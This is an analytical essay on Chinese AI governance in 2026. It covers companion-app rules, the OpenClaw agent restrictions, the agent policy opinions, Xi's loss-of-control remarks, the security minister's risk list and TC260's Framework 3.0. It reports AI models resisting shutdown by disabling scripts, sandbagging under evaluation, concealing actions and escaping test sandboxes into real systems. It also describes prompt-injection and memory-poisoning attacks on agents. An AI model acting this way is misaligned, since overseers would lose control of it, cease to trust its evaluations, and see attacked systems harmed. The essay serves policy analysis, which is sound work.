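The CAC had practical reasons to regulate AI companions. China already limited how long minors could play video games and required a "minor mode" on mobile internet services, and the companion rules apply the same tools to AI. Chinese policy discussions often cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.ai. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* reports a case in China of a teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its replies. If people could blame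 an app for a death, the result might be online anger like that after the Wuhan accident.

An AI companion is also an unusually effective way to spread opinions. A user may talk to it every day for months and trust it more than a news site, and there is no public post for a platform to delete. If it repeats a rumour about a bank failure, the user may believe it as they would a friend. Framework 2.0 had listed addiction to such products and their ability to influence behaviour as risks. A company must therefore carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

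The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) says regulators are moving beyond content to AI's wider influence on psychology, behaviour and social relations. Officials who worry that AI may change people's views on having children would probably not welcome virtual spouses. This is an inference, because the CAC states only general aims, such as sound development, national security, the public interest and people's rights.

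### Stability measures or ordinary protection

A simpler reading is that China is protecting consumers and workers, as other governments do. This explains most of the companion rules. Like China's rules, California's law of October 2025 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, refer people at risk of suicide to help, and suggest a break, though after three hours rather than China's two. Some commentators also treat AI companions as a consumer protection issue. Chinese lawyers interviewed about companion robots by Legal Daily (2026) talked about privacy, product liability and advertisements that promise to cure loneliness. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the rules for defining vulnerable users too narrowly, and want companies to also consider a user's mental condition.

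The ban on subversion doesn't fit that reading, but it is weak evidence of why the CAC wrote these rules, because a similar list of bans appears in nearly all its rules on generated content. The largest fine in the rules is for harm to life or health, though political offences can bring heavier penalties under other laws. Enforcement differs more from California's, where users can sue a company for damages under the law itself. In China the CAC supervises companies, and a user who is harmed has to rely on general civil law.

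The case for stability as a motive is stronger for jobs. Officials apparently changed their minds after an outcry that began with four idle taxis, long before anyone had measured large job losses. They have tried to calm public fear as well as reduce unemployment, and have planned for the possibility that AI will cause mass unemployment. The General Office also tells departments to respond jointly to AI-related "labour relations risks", which treats workplace disputes as something for the authorities to contain.

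Much of the policy would still help workers, whatever its motive. Dismissed employees who win at arbitration are better off, and officials who fear unrest have good reason to make sure insurance money arrives on time. Protecting workers and preventing unrest conflict mainly when workers act together. The Opinions mention better mechanisms for negotiating over workers' rights, but not trade unions or strikes.

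## January to July 2026: AI agents and Xi Jinping's warning

### The January study session

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", the technologies the Party hopes will drive growth. They include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, briefed the members. A few months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority.

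Xi then made five points. The first four dealt with planning, research, companies and funding. In the fifth, on governance, he asked for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He wanted officials to prepare for new risks such as "technological loss of control" (技术失控), ethical lapses and the abuse of data. He used the phrase only once in the speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), and didn't explain it. The session covered many fields, so he could have meant an engineered microbe or a brain implant as well as a robot.

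Those words became public four months after the session, when the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi (2026), printed the full speech on 1 June. In Xinhua's summary, published the day after the session, Xi tells officials only to "guard against related risks".

The missing phrase is also a reason to be cautious about Xi's earlier speeches. Specialists said that he named no particular danger in his April 2025 remarks on AI, but they were relying on a similar summary, so he may have mentioned loss of control then too.

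### Lobster fever

Xi also warned local governments in January against wasting money on fashionable projects. Within six weeks, several were subsidising OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger.

OpenClaw had come out the previous November. With the user's permission, it can read files, open a browser and run programs on the user's computer. People send it instructions through a messaging app, and it clears their inbox, books a restaurant or checks them in for a flight. Its Chinese nickname is "lobster". Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes how quickly Chinese cloud companies adopted it.

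Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax offered to install OpenClaw with one click. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that Hefei's high-tech zone promised OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan (1.4 million dollars) in vouchers for computing power, and a district of Shenzhen offered up to 4 million yuan. MiniMax's shares rose nearly 640% in the two months after its stock market listing, which made it worth more than Baidu.

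### Why banks and state bodies restricted it

An agent like OpenClaw is risky because it has access to private data, can communicate with the outside world and reads material from strangers. A bank clerk might ask it to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the computer's passwords. The agent may treat the instruction as if it came from the clerk and send them. The filters that Chinese companies built for chatbots would probably miss the instruction because it contains nothing politically sensitive.

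The national computer emergency centre described attacks of this kind in an alert on 10 March. It also warned about weak default settings, malicious plugins and agents that misunderstood an order and deleted important emails.

By then, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about OpenClaw, according to unnamed people familiar with them cited in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Some employees could no longer install the software on office computers or on personal phones connected to the office network. One person said the ban also applied to the families of military personnel. Other notices allowed OpenClaw with prior approval, so the policy as a whole fell short of a ban. The central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans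 OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

On 11 March a platform under MIIT that collects reports of software flaws published advice for all users. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises its "six dos and six don'ts". The Chinese text also sets out the main dangers in four kinds of use:

| Use | Main dangers | Some of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Malicious plugins; attacks that spread through a company's network | A separate network; no unapproved agents; complete logs |
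| Programming and maintenance | Leaked passwords; hijacked machines | An isolated environment; no administrator rights; human approval for important steps |
| Personal assistant | Stolen personal data; deleted files | Access only to the folders it needs; a second confirmation for risky commands |
| Financial trading | Wrong trades; stolen accounts | Human review; a circuit breaker; a second confirmation |

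The platform used the Chinese term for loss of control when discussing financial trading. It warned that in extreme cases an agent without a circuit breaker could get out of control (智能体失控) and place orders repeatedly. This is close to the strict sense of the term, because the agent would be acting without its operator's approval. But the cause would be a software fault, and the platform did not suggest that the agent would resist being switched off.

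On 13 March, the police ministry's cybersecurity centre went a little further, warning that agents might exceed their permissions, ignore users' instructions, delete data or take over a device (Cui 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). One user had already reported that their agent "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages.

The Star also mentions Beijing's concern about "loss of control" over a potentially ground-breaking technology, but it compares this with the Party's campaign against powerful internet companies such as Alibaba. In that sense, the Party could lose control of AI even if every agent did exactly what its user wanted.

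Officials responded to OpenClaw within days, protecting the state's own data and the banks first, but they didn't stop the public from using it. On 22 March, the emergency centre and an industry association issued guidelines advising individuals to install it only on a separate device or in an isolated environment and to keep sensitive personal data away from it. Tencent and JD.com kept introducing OpenClaw products as the notices went out, and some brokerages were trying it for research. The episode is good evidence that officials worried about hacking and leaks, but weaker evidence that they worried about AI with aims of its own.

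### The May opinions on agents

On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the first national policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, published by Geopolitechs, has a full translation. Of the policy's 38 points, 19 propose uses for agents, such as grading homework, dispatching electricity and organising evidence for courts. Another proposed use is helping platforms with "public opinion guidance", so the Party also expects agents to help it manage what people think.

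An official at the Cyberspace Administration of China listed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control over agents' behaviour as risks in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). In the same answer, the official also cited the State Council's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

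The agencies want developers to distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that it may make by itself. An agent that manages a family's money might let the parents decide whether to take out a loan, ask before paying a bill, and compare insurance prices on its own. The agencies do not assign any actual decisions to these categories.

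Whatever the category, users must keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it. This is hard to ensure because people use agents to avoid watching every step. If a user learns of a decision afterwards, the final say matters only if the action can be undone. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

The opinions also call for tools to "detect, intervene in, block, and recover from" improper behaviour by agents, in the newsletter Sinocism's translation. Such tools might notice that an agent was deleting a company's records, interrupt it, cut off its access and restore the files. But the passage appears in the chapter on technical foundations as a goal for research and development, and doesn't oblige a company to have these tools before it releases an agent. Improper behaviour includes anything that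 breaks the rules, and another point requires agents' behaviour to comply with "mainstream societal values", so the tools could block a forbidden political post as well as a dangerous command.

"Loss of operational control" appears in the point on agents' built-in security, after poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The agencies do not define it. After the alerts in March, they were probably thinking of something like the agent that keeps placing trades, though the phrase could also cover one that evades its operator. They ask for research into security tests and say officials should explore a system for evaluating agents, but they set no pass rates like those for chatbots' political answers.

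### Whether the opinions bind anyone

Published accounts give different impressions of how binding the opinions are. Geopolitechs writes that agents in sensitive sectors will face filing, testing and product recalls. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the opinions "implementation guidelines".

The text of the opinions supports Xinhua's description. It has no effective date or penalties, and much of it consists of calls to explore, study, encourage or improve something. The closing chapter makes the three agencies and other departments responsible for carrying out the opinions. An agent company therefore can't be punished for violating the opinions themselves. It can still violate the 2023 chatbot rules, if its agent generates content for the public, or the data and cybersecurity laws.

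The strictest passage covers sensitive sectors and key industries, where the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide what agents may be used for and to impose filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". Under this wording, regulators still need a separate rule before they can order a recall. The agencies also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. The opinions alone do not make these plans binding, but the plans could become binding, as Geopolitechs expects.

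For everyday entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer companies to assess themselves, with help from platforms and industry associations. A personal assistant like OpenClaw would presumably fall into this lighter category unless somebody used it in a bank or a government office. The March restrictions followed the same division.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find American fears about runaway agents exaggerated. They argue that an agent that set out to earn money online and rent more computers would need credit, computing power and permissions, and that people can limit all of these or shut the agent down. This argument is reasonable for an agent inside a well-run company but less convincing for OpenClaw, whose default settings left many installations open to anyone on the internet without a password. Somebody has to set the limits, and officials had just spent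 a month asking users to do so.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

In July Xi spoke about AI's dangers twice in ten days. On 8 July he told a meeting of scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The consultancy Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), took this to mean that he had gone from thinking AI might go wrong to thinking it already was. The evidence for this interpretation is thin, because it relies on one phrase in an otherwise upbeat speech.

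On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. The presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke after him, as did the UN Secretary-General. The official English text of his speech is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

Xi began with questions that he said humanity had to answer. In the Chinese text, the first is how humans are to get along with machines "when machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考). The official English, "How to get along with thinking machines?", loses the sense that something new is starting. Next he asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translators chose "security", while the unofficial version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has "safety", and either word fits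 the question.

He then offered four "observations", the second of which was about risk. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He said countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and use laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end of the speech, he asked countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

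The last phrase is new. The words "always under human control" were already in the 2021 ethics norms and Xi's Global Initiative. According to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, one of several specialists DigiChina asked to comment on the conference, this was the first time Xi was known to have used "loss of control" (失控) about AI specifically. In January he had applied the term to technology in general.

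The English summary that the Foreign Ministry published the same day, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), keeps "always under human control" but leaves out "forestall loss of control". Even given Xinhua's omission in January, general trimming is a simpler explanation than an effort to hide the phrase. The summary cuts most of Xi's closing remarks, including a line about guiding AI with "human wisdom". It also drops the sentence about a trusted tool, which nobody would have had a reason to hide. Unlike in January, the full text came out on the day of the speech.

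### What Xi may have meant

Arcesati thinks Xi most likely meant the risk of AI systems misbehaving. She finds it unclear from the speech and other policy signals whether China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry about alignment. She sees one possible sign that they do in the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

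The words are only a weak sign that Xi had a rogue system in mind. They correspond to two of the three classes in Framework 2.0, and his reference to abuse and malicious use covers the third, risks from how people use AI. In version 1.0, TC260 had classed AI that seizes power as an application risk, not an inherent one, so Xi could have taken "inherent" from the Framework without thinking of a rogue system. The wording does suggest that his speechwriters were using the vocabulary of China's AI safety specialists.

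Arcesati also points to an essay that appeared in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, the day before Xi spoke. She doesn't name it, but it is very probably *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Be a Tool for People"), which Qiushi posted online on 15 July for its mid-July issue. The byline is Wen Ping, a pen name for commentaries, and the title resembles Xi's sentence about a trusted tool.

Arcesati reads the essay as suggesting that the Party is moving towards a wider idea of human control, in which people also keep their own judgement, sense of agency and power. By this standard, people can lose control even to a system that works perfectly. If a judge signs whatever ruling the software drafts, the software is in effect deciding the cases, even though the judge could switch it off at any moment. A student who has never written an essay without a chatbot has lost control in a similar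 way.

If Xi had this wider idea in mind, the July warning also relates to the rules on AI companions, under which companies must not foster dependence. The warning would then be less specifically about machines that escape their operators' control. The two ideas are compatible, since people who have stopped checking an AI system's decisions would be slow to notice when it began to disobey. A commentary under a pen name, even in the Party's leading journal, is uncertain evidence of what Xi himself thinks.

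### Growth, open source and the next rules

Xi spoke first about growth, urging countries to encourage open source, support industry and bring AI into every sector. He later said China's core AI industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, the State Council's 2017 target for 2030. The official English text uses the term "smart economy" industries, however, so the figure and the target may not measure the same thing. In the passage on risk, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American restrictions on technology. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

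Much of the speech was an offer to developing countries. Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years and announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. Around the same time, the CAC released an initiative on the global governance of agents, with a section on respecting different models of governance. Governments deciding whether to rely on Chinese AI would want to hear that China took the risks of AI seriously, so Xi had a reason to mention loss of control in Shanghai whatever he believed about it.

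Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". She notes that Chinese leaders usually left safety until the end of their remarks or mentioned it briefly with other subjects. She connects the change to the progress of Chinese models. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem and regulate particular uses instead. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model powerful enough to alarm policymakers in Washington, to coincide with the conference. Lu leaves open whether the shift is sincere or opportunistic, and notes that China still requires little of the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

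Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of what models can do before release, and stricter limits on what companies may release. She cites Xi's call for laws, monitoring and emergency response. But he had asked for nearly the same things in April 2025, and no binding rule on extreme risks followed that year. In 2026, however, he named the danger publicly, and ministries had already dealt with a popular agent that could do real damage.

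Growth and human control conflict most directly over open-source models, because a company can't recall a model it has published. Schaefer thinks Xi is not ready to give up open source, because cheap Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology. She also sees pressure against open source from the rising cost of training, which tempts companies to charge for their best models, and from the growing danger of giving powerful models away.

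Press reports in July suggested that Beijing might restrict access to some Chinese open models. Arcesati could not tell whether officials feared that the models were unsafe or that foreigners would acquire Chinese know-how. A rule that kept new models from foreign users but let Chinese companies download them freely would suggest concern about know-how. If officials thought the models were unsafe, they would have reason to require tests before anyone, in China or abroad, could download them.

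## September to December 2026: the security minister's list and the third safety framework

Two months after Xi spoke in Shanghai about losing control of AI, two official accounts of AI's dangers came out on consecutive days. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article listing six risks, which did not include AI escaping human control. On 14 September, the standards committee TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which cites reports of models that did not shut down when instructed to. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided TC260's work on the framework and publishes the magazine that carried Chen's article.

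### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen began by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition, in the text that Caixin published. He then turned to the risks. In the Chinese version, which the financial website JRJ carried, they come in this order:

1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. Cyberattacks: new models make it much easier to find software flaws and write malicious code.
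3. Spying and leaks: foreign agencies gather Chinese data with AI, and Chinese users hand data to foreign AI services.
4. Technological monopoly: certain countries restrict other countries' access to advanced technology.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions cause problems that existing laws handle badly.
6. Warfare: the side with the better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield.

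Chen connected the first risk to the scale of AI use. By June 2026 China had more than 500 million users of AI products, and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Anyone who wants to spread a rumour can now produce convincing videos and posts cheaply and in bulk, which Chen called a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Chen was writing about enemies who use a model for propaganda, which they could do even with a model that follows every instruction. The 2023 chatbot rules deal with a different problem, which is what a company's own model may output to its users.

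On cyberattacks, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI. Part of the danger is that attackers can combine security flaws, for example by using one to get into an office computer at a power company and another to get from there to the controls of the grid. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk and link them into an attack route automatically, and that this seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure.

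The third risk is that foreign spies use AI to search for state data, trade secrets and personal information, and that Chinese users give such material away themselves. For example, an engineer who asks a foreign chatbot to tidy up a confidential report has sent the report abroad. Chen added that open-source agents such as OpenClaw could leak their users' data or let an outsider take over the users' devices.

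His evidence on warfare came from the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He wrote that AI had helped combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions there, and that it was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

None of the six risks involves AI acting against the wishes of the people who run it. In the second, someone orders the automated attacks, and in the third, an intruder takes over the agent. The fifth comes closest, because Chen mentions systems that make decisions automatically, but he complains only that it is hard to establish who is responsible for them. The list also omits job losses, although the government was preparing its policy on AI and employment at the time.

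Chen's job explains some of this. His ministry catches spies, and five of his six risks involve a foreign rival or another human adversary. He mostly uses *anquan* to mean security against enemies, whereas TC260 translates the word as "safety" in the title of its Framework. But Xi had asked in July for measures to prevent loss of control, and Chen could easily have included the phrase in his list. Instead, he quoted Xi in his introduction on keeping the initiative in developing and governing AI.

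Chen's remedies follow from his list. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also wanted more research on chips and basic software, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. The platform could in principle watch for models that evade their operators, but if its designers worked from Chen's six risks, they would build it to look for hackers, spies and rumours.

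### What had changed since 2023 and 2025

Chen had written for the same magazine in 2023, about national security in the digital era. Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen called the vulnerability of critical infrastructure the "biggest hidden risk". He imagined disrupted transport, chaos in financial markets and power cuts. He called online rumours the most common hazard and described AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change how a population thinks.

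Two years later, Chen wrote about cybersecurity. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reported that he saw the greatest external risk in foreign efforts to hold back China's cyber technology and block its international cooperation. He also warned of political infiltration, cyberattacks, espionage and terrorism. He mentioned a new industrial revolution, led by AI, as part of the background to these dangers.

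| Year | Subject | Danger he stressed most or put first | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | National security in the digital era | Attacks on critical infrastructure | A tool of cognitive warfare |
| 2025 | Cybersecurity | Foreign containment | Part of the background |
| 2026 | AI | Political rumours and hostile propaganda | The subject of the article |

Foreign containment fell from first on Chen's 2025 list to fourth on his 2026 list, which also dropped terrorism as a separate item and added warfare and social governance. The order is weak evidence that his priorities changed, because the first list covered cyber risks and the second covered AI risks. Extremists who recruit on the dark web, for example, naturally belong on a list of cyber risks but may not belong on a list of AI risks.

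The first three items on Chen's AI list are hostile propaganda, attacks on infrastructure and stolen data, all of which he wrote about before he wrote about AI at any length. He seems to have asked how AI would change the threats that his ministry already fought. With that approach, he would notice a better hacking tool immediately, but he could easily miss a danger that doesn't come from an enemy.

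### The CAC's list of 1 September

Twelve days before Chen's article, a CAC official gave a very different list. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the agency's cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five risks at a press conference on 1 September.

The first risk Wang listed was the technology's built-in weakness. Developers can't fully explain a model's reasoning, and a tiny change in its input may produce a wrong answer. The second was "extreme loss of control" (极端失控), together with models' growing ability to find software flaws. Wang said that several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which agents escaped their test sandboxes and attacked real systems. Wang was thus describing loss of control in the strict sense as something that had already happened.

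Agents like OpenClaw came third, mainly because attackers could use them to spy or to break into a network. Misuse was fourth, and included unlawful content, dangerous biological research and falling demand for traditional labour. "Technological hegemony" was fifth. Under that heading, Wang complained about export controls and about countries that used their advantage in training data to spread their own values.

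The CAC, the agency best known for controlling online content, had therefore put a runaway agent ahead of harmful information. Wang's bureau, one of several in the CAC, deals with network security, which helps explain the order. A colleague responsible for online content might have started with rumours. Still, the list shows that before Chen published, a CAC official had spoken at a public event about the danger that Chen left out.

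### Version 3.0 of the Framework

TC260 released the new version in Jinan at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC centre for data and technology, companies and other research institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The document is 130 pages long, with the Chinese text followed by the English.

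The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a year in which AI moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". It says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, and that dangers in cyberspace can now spread into the physical world. It then raises the more distant possibility that the speed and direction of AI's progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. It says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through "recursive self-improvement", and that the possibility of losing control of this progress "requires attention and vigilance".

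In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned about recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months later, an official text described it as a trend that had begun. The drafters don't predict that humans will lose control, and they give no date or threshold at which the trend would become dangerous.

The principles that follow balance this worry against growth. Promoting innovation is the "first priority", while preventing risks is the starting point and goal of governance. Officials should act promptly against threats to people's rights, the public interest, national security, and "human survival and development". The principles also call for research towards internationally shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. These norms should rest on consensus, but the text does not specify whose.

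As in version 2.0, the last principle is about preventing loss of control, but it now singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control. Its closing lines repeat almost word for word Xi's July remarks on keeping AI under human control, as quoted in a Xinhua commentary. Anyone drafting a rule against runaway agents can now cite both Xi and the standards committee.

### From a future scenario to reported incidents

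The three versions describe loss of control in increasingly definite terms. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the wording of the first two:

| Version | What AI might do | How likely the drafters thought it | Principle on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | Could not be ruled out in the future | None |
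| 2.0 (September 2025) | Obtain resources, copy itself and seek power after a sudden leap in intelligence | Could not be ruled out in the future | Trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Take permissions and resources without approval, deceive testers, hide its abilities and refuse instructions; possibly escape human control | Reported in individual models; wider loss of control still a possibility | The same, with agents named as a prominent risk |

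Version 3.0 presents its evidence in a box headed "risk of unexpected autonomous behaviour". The box cites industry reports that some models kept working after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down. Other models noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment to get a better score and intruded into real systems outside. The box names no model, company or country.

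Version 1.0 of the framework classed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk. Version 3.0 puts a possible escape from human control among the secondary risks, but lists deception and refusal to obey among the inherent risks of models, in the same group as false output. This placement matters because a developer can test a model for a defect and try to correct it before release, whereas nobody is obviously responsible for a distant change in the relationship between humans and machines.

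Testing is harder than this suggests because a model could hide a dangerous ability whenever it notices a test, which is the second kind of incident in the box. A good result then wouldn't show that the model is safe. The drafters acknowledge that such behaviour casts doubt on evaluations. China's filing system relies on tests before release, so regulators would face the same problem if they extended the system from checking political answers to checking for dangerous abilities.

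In the passage on cyberattacks, the drafters warn that an agent with a legitimate task may overstep the rules, "spontaneously" form an intention to attack, and carry out the attack by itself. In severe cases, they say, such attacks could cause large-scale incidents without any warning. Suppose a company tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a programming test. The agent might discover that the answers are on another company's server and break in to get them. A filter that looked for malicious requests from users would miss this, because nobody asked for the attack.

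### Agents, robots and harmful content

Agents are the first group of application risks in version 3.0, which distinguishes four kinds of problem: an agent may have too many permissions, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false information in its memory and act on it later. The last kind can be hard to trace. If a poisoned web page leads an agent to remember the wrong bank account for a supplier, the agent might send money there weeks later.

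Robots and other machines with AI come second. A false sensor reading can cause a machine to injure someone, and users may become emotionally dependent on a robot that cares for them. The framework also warns about groups of machines, because one faulty vehicle in a coordinated fleet could pass its error on to the rest. It uses the Chinese term for loss of control here too, but more loosely, to mean that a machine malfunctions.

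Cyberattacks are third. In version 1.0, the first application risk was harmful content, including threats to ideological security, so TC260 now lists risks from actions ahead of risks from content. The change fits the preface, though TC260 may simply have put the newest risks first. Content also remains important elsewhere in the framework. For example, the inherent risks include false or biased training data, which can damage a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce unlawful information.

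Version 3.0 therefore uses "alignment" for two problems. One is that a model hasn't properly absorbed safety rules, which is close to what AI safety researchers usually mean by the term. The other is that training data has given a model the wrong values, and in China unlawful information includes much political speech. A company could report progress on alignment after improving either, so the term alone is poor evidence that Chinese developers are working on loss of control.

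The drafters first criticise closed models, because outsiders can't easily audit safeguards that one company designs by itself. They then recognise that users may remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models, and that the developer can't then repair every copy. Chinese officials also have a practical argument for openness. The Straits Times reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful for the work.

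### Grading, testing and responsibility

Version 3.0 grades a risk by the same three factors as version 2.0: the use, the AI's intelligence and its reach. The response should match the grade. For example, a model that helps to control a province's electricity supply should have much stricter safeguards than the same model recommending films to a few hundred people. The longest of the new version's three appendices is on managing the risks of agents, and is much longer than the one on grading.

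The drafters give separate safety advice to those who develop models and those who deploy, operate or use applications. This division is useful for agents, since a developer may not know that a bank has allowed its agent to move money. It could also let each party blame another after an accident. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the state radio website, says companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal from service.

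The Framework also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. These limit a company's legal risk during a trial, whereas the sandboxes that models broke out of are technical barriers around a computer program. A regulatory sandbox contains the AI only if officials also require effective technical barriers.

Accounts of how much testing already exists are hard to reconcile. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that China had built a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li may have been describing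 how the system was designed to work, and Wang how it worked at the time. Neither mentioned testing whether a model resists being shut down.

Version 3.0 is voluntary, like its predecessors. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to serve as a benchmark and says regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products (interview in China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). A company that ignores the framework's advice on agents breaks no rule, but after an accident it might have to explain to a regulator why it ignored the advice.

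### Calls to slow down

In September, American AI executives also warned that the most advanced systems might escape human control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Beijing was not interested in slowing down on Washington's terms. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

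The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the People's Daily, attacked Anthropic's call as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. It often takes a harsher tone than Chinese diplomats, so its attack is a better guide to the mood in state media than to the details of policy. Beijing's official line was milder. It said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and supported a framework led by the United Nations, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026).

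Beijing had reasons to refuse that don't depend on how dangerous it thinks AI is. American export controls already limit China's access to advanced chips, and a slowdown that began while American companies were ahead could preserve their lead. China would also have to trust that those companies had slowed down. The proposal was especially awkward coming from Anthropic, because Chen had just named one of its models as a threat to China's infrastructure. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports the rejection alongside Chen's warning. The two are consistent, since a minister who fears foreign models has little reason to want weaker Chinese ones.

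The refusal is harder to reconcile with the preface to version 3.0. If AI's progress may outrun human control, its speed is part of the problem, and better tests may not arrive in time. Officials could reply that they can make AI safer while it develops, and that the Framework is meant to do this. Most Chinese policymakers take this view, regarding AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Rivalry also influenced the American response. President Trump brushed off the warnings to protect the American lead over China, according to another headline in The Straits Times.

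China also has not adopted a second idea from Anthropic, to place independent monitors inside AI companies. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and outside bodies and researchers are expected to test and audit open models. Outside assessors see what a company submits or publishes, but a monitor inside the company could also see a model that only its own staff use, which China's filing rules don't cover.

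### Kimi K3 and foreign test reports

In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The incident made it harder to claim that only American models do this.

The nearest thing to an official reaction came from Wang Lihong on 1 September. Under the heading of technological hegemony, Wang accused "individual countries" of using their influence over public opinion to produce untrue test reports on large models and smear other countries' technology. Wang named no model or institute. The remark could refer to the British test, or equally to the American government's critical evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

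At the same press conference, Wang had treated reports of escaped agents at "technology giants" as a reason for high vigilance. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since some foreign reports may be accurate and others not. But officials who accept test results about American models and dismiss those about Chinese models would learn about the danger only from other countries' mistakes. TC260's box on unexpected behaviour leaves out all names, which avoids this problem and lets Chinese developers read it as a warning about their own models.

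### Talks, standards and a possible law

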